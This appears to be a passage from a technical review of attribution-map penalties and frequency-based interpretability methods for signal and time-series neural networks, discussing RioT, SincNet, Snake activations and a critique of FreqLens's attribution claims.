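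Research on bearing faults has produced similar penalties that don't act on attribution maps. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, describes a loss that compares predicted fault frequencies with known ones so that the network's internal features encode them. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) adds a penalty when the network predicts an outer-ring fault but the envelope spectrum's amplitude at the outer-ring frequency is below a threshold. The penalty equals the shortfall. As printed, it depends only on the recording and the predicted class, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient descent can't reduce it. Multiplying the shortfall by the predicted probability of the fault would solve this.

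### How a map can improve while the predictions stay the same

A penalty on attribution maps may train a network to produce the right map without changing what it relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved that this is possible for networks that end in a softmax. The softmax uses only the differences between class scores, so we can add the same function of the input, whatever it is, to every score without changing the predictions. The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of that function.

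Suppose one class score is the energy of tone u and the other is the energy of tone v. Subtracting the energy of u from both makes the first score zero for every signal, so its attribution map is blank. The second score becomes the energy of v minus the energy of u. All the probabilities stay the same, so the network's output still depends on u as much as before.

The Fourier prior has the same loophole if we apply it to a class score before the softmax. For the 200-hertz tone, we can add a slow cosine template to both scores, with a gradient nine times as strong as the detector's. The tone then makes up only a tenth of the map, and the penalty falls from 0.72 to 0.07, but the predictions don't change.

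We can close this loophole by penalising the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A network with a single yes-or-no score doesn't have this loophole. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that even the gradient of the loss can change a lot while the loss barely does, as with the small, fast term 0.01 sin 100x in earlier examples. The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so we need experiments to find out what training does.

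### Planted shortcuts as a test of reliance

Researchers can test an attribution penalty by planting a shortcut in the training data, training one network with the penalty and one without, and comparing their accuracy on data where the shortcut is absent or random. If the penalty removes the shortcut from the attribution map but accuracy stays low, the network probably still relies on the shortcut. Training a third network with a penalty on randomly chosen regions shows whether it matters which regions are penalized.

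In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) ran most of this experiment on time series. Their method, RioT, penalises attribution in time intervals or at frequencies that a person has marked as irrelevant. The table shows the test accuracy of a convolutional network on data without the shortcut, before and after adding the penalty.

| Dataset | Trained without a shortcut | Shortcut in time | Shortcut in frequency |
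|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.99 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.90 |
| Ford A | 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Ford B | 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.10 → 0.54 | 0.27 → 0.45 |

The penalty usually raised accuracy, so it changed what the network relied on, but it rarely recovered all of the loss. With both shortcuts in the Sleep data, accuracy was 0.10 without a penalty. Penalising only the time shortcut raised it to 0.24, and penalising only the frequency shortcut lowered it to 0.04, because the network switched to the remaining shortcut. Penalising both raised it to 0.48, so someone has to know about every shortcut for the method to work.

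Kraus and colleagues also recorded data from a metal press running at varying speeds, which affect the sensor curve but not the quality of the parts. Marking two of the affected regions of the curve raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.78, and marking all four raised it to 0.82. A network trained on data without this problem reached 0.95.

RioT computes its frequency map by taking the DFT of the finished time map, so it can miss the decisive frequency, as it did for the two-tone classifier. Kraus and colleagues change IG by multiplying the average gradient by the absolute distance from the baseline, which happens to help. With a zero baseline, the energy detector's map then has its strongest component at 200 hertz, the frequency of the tone, instead of 400. However, the scores no longer add up to the output.

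They marked some regions at random, and in one forecasting task the method still brought notable improvements when much of the feedback was wrong, but they did not test a completely random penalty. That is a reason for caution, because Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found that the right regions could be unnecessary. They studied networks that answer questions about pictures, using a test set in which the usual answers to each type of question differ from those in training. Training a network to be sensitive to the regions that people considered important raised its test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, but using irrelevant regions gave 48.0% and random ones 48.1%. Training accuracy fell by at least 10 points each time. They conclude that the penalty merely stopped the networks from memorising typical answers, and a simple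 penalty without any regions worked as well (48.9%).

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared maps and accuracy on chest X-rays. The angle of the X-ray predicted pneumonia in the training set, and this relation was reversed in the test set. The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and how well IG maps overlapped with the regions experts had marked.

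| Training | AUC | Map overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the marked region | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Same internal features with and without the background | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The gradient penalty gave the best maps of the three, but the network's predictions were still no better than chance. The network that performed best under the reversal had the worst maps. On artificial images with a planted shortcut, however, networks with better maps also made better predictions, so success on artificial data may not carry over to real recordings.

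Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) test the objection most directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. Penalties on attribution maps raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and more clearly shifted what the networks relied on.

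In one case, combining both approaches improved accuracy, reliance and the look of the maps, but the maps did worse when Dembinsky and colleagues tested them by altering the highlighted pixels. They explain that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had.

Penalties on attribution maps can change what a network relies on, as RioT shows, but a better map is poor evidence that the network has changed. For signals with a known irrelevant frequency, filtering it out of some training recordings seems a more direct remedy. This would work even for a hum that lasts the whole recording, which can't be removed by cutting out a stretch of time. Masking helped less with the colour cast because it also covered the clothing, and filtering would have the same problem if the hum shared its frequencies with the real evidence.

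Tseng and colleagues report that the Fourier prior makes networks rely less on the background proportion of the bases G and C, but they measured reliance with attribution scores. The claim has not been tested directly by changing the background bases and recording the change in output.

### Learnable band-pass filters

Ravanelli and Bengio restricted the first layer of a speech network in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018). Each of its filters passes one band of frequencies, and training can adjust only the two edges of the band. *Acoustic Model Adaptation from Raw Waveforms with SincNet* (2019) gives the filter as

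g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x and frequencies are in cycles per sample. The first term passes everything below f₂, and the second takes away everything below f₁. At 8,000 samples per second, f₁ = 0.02 and f₂ = 0.03 give a band from 160 to 240 hertz. An ordinary filter 100 samples long has 100 adjustable weights, but this one has two at any length.

*Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018) compares the filters of SincNet and an ordinary network, both trained to identify speakers. Some of the ordinary network's filters had noisy frequency responses or passed several separate bands, while SincNet's had clean bands by design. This makes SincNet's first layer easier to interpret, but the comparison does not test attribution maps.

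There is little reason to expect clean filters to produce clean time maps. The hand-built classifier for 1- and 4-hertz tones had ideal filters, yet one of its time maps changed sign. SincNet does restrict which frequencies can matter. If no filter passes a frequency, the rest of the network hardly receives it, so its score in a frequency map should be close to zero. But the filters can't show which of the passed bands the later layers use.

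### Periodic activations and cyclic networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it continues in a straight line far outside its training range. It can't continue a sine wave it learned from a few cycles. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proposes replacing the ReLU with x + sin²(x), an activation called Snake. Snake rises overall but has a repeating part, which the network can use to continue a cycle.

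*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) later reported less encouraging results. The frequency in Snake networks often rose as high as possible, and the networks missed the solution that matches the true Fourier coefficients. When the frequency was trainable, they failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

Both papers are about prediction, and periodic activations could even make attribution maps worse. In a forecasting problem where the input is time, an activation that repeats as its input grows also repeats over time. But if the input is a waveform, the activation repeats with the value of each sample, which is unrelated to the signal's period. The slope of x + sin²(x) is 1 + sin(2x), which swings between 0 and 2 as x changes. These swings would carry over into gradient maps and could make them less regular than with a ReLU.

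When a network is invariant to cyclic shifts, the equivariance proof does guarantee that its IG map shifts with the input. Zhang and Bloom proposed such networks in 2021 for variable stars, whose brightness rises and falls periodically. Astronomers often fold a star's measurements into a single cycle with an arbitrary starting point.

This guarantee holds even for an untrained network, so it can't show that the network uses the right features. Higher classification accuracy can't show this either. Folding also removes the repetition before the network receives the data. The map can highlight part of a cycle, such as a steep rise, but it could look just as orderly if astronomers folded the data at the wrong period.

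### FreqLens and its residual path

*FreqLens* goes further and makes the explanation part of the computation. It forecasts a time series by adding contributions from frequencies that it learns during training:

1. Define 32 cosines, cos(2πfᵢt + φᵢ), with adjustable frequencies and phases.
2. Measure how strongly each cosine is present in the last 96 time steps.
3. Select the eight most important cosines, and let a separate small network turn each one's strength into a contribution to the forecast.
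4. Add the eight contributions.
5. Combine the sum with the forecast of another network, the residual path:

forecast = α × (sum of contributions) + (1 − α) × (residual forecast)

Training sets α to a value between 0 and 1. Each frequency's attribution score is its contribution to the frequency part of the forecast. Because step 4 is a plain sum, the scores add up to that part, and removing a frequency changes it by exactly that frequency's score. The scores are therefore also Shapley values.

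The guarantee does not cover the residual path, which receives the full raw input and can use the daily cycle as freely as the frequency part can. The results suggest that the model's accuracy depends mostly on this path. On hourly road traffic, the mean squared error was 0.268 with the residual path and 3.14 without it. The data are scaled to a variance of one, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

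Deleting frequencies leads to the same conclusion. Removing the top eight, as many as the network selects, changed the traffic forecasts by about 0.0000015, while their typical error was 0.52. The paper attributes the tiny changes partly to the scaling of the data, but the same scaling applies to the errors. It also argues that the guarantee holds regardless of this test, which is true for the sum of contributions, but the forecast hardly seems to depend on that sum. The paper takes the learned α of 0.59 to mean that the frequencies explain about 60% of the prediction, which would be right only if both parts were similar in size.

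The whole network has mixed results at forecasting. Its mean squared error was well below the best competitor's on weather data (0.081 against 0.172) and traffic data (0.268 against 0.442), but far above it on electricity demand (0.761 against 0.163). The traffic figures imply a lead of 0.174, but the paper's significance test lists it as 0.252.

The paper also presents the learned frequencies as discoveries. In all five training runs on traffic, the network had cosines with periods near 24.6 and 11.8 hours, close to the daily and half-daily cycles. But the 32 starting periods are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 96 hours and already include 24.3 and 11.5 hours. Neighbouring periods differ by about 13%, so any cycle in this range lies within 7% of one of them. The paper counts a period as a match if it is within 15% of the cycle, so the network would meet this criterion before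 training.

On weather data, every run found a "weekly" cycle of exactly 160.0 hours, although a week has 168. The design caps the period at ten times the 16-hour input window, which is 160 hours. The frequency probably just moved to the edge of its range, where a cosine looks almost like a straight line within the window.

The phases are also a problem because they are fixed after training, so each cosine works like the fixed template described earlier. In a single series, a daily cycle six hours out of step with the 24-hour cosine gets a score of zero, however strong it is. A second cosine with the same period and a different phase could detect it, but training penalises frequencies that lie close together. A stricter version of FreqLens could pair every cosine with a sine and give the residual path only what remains after subtracting both.
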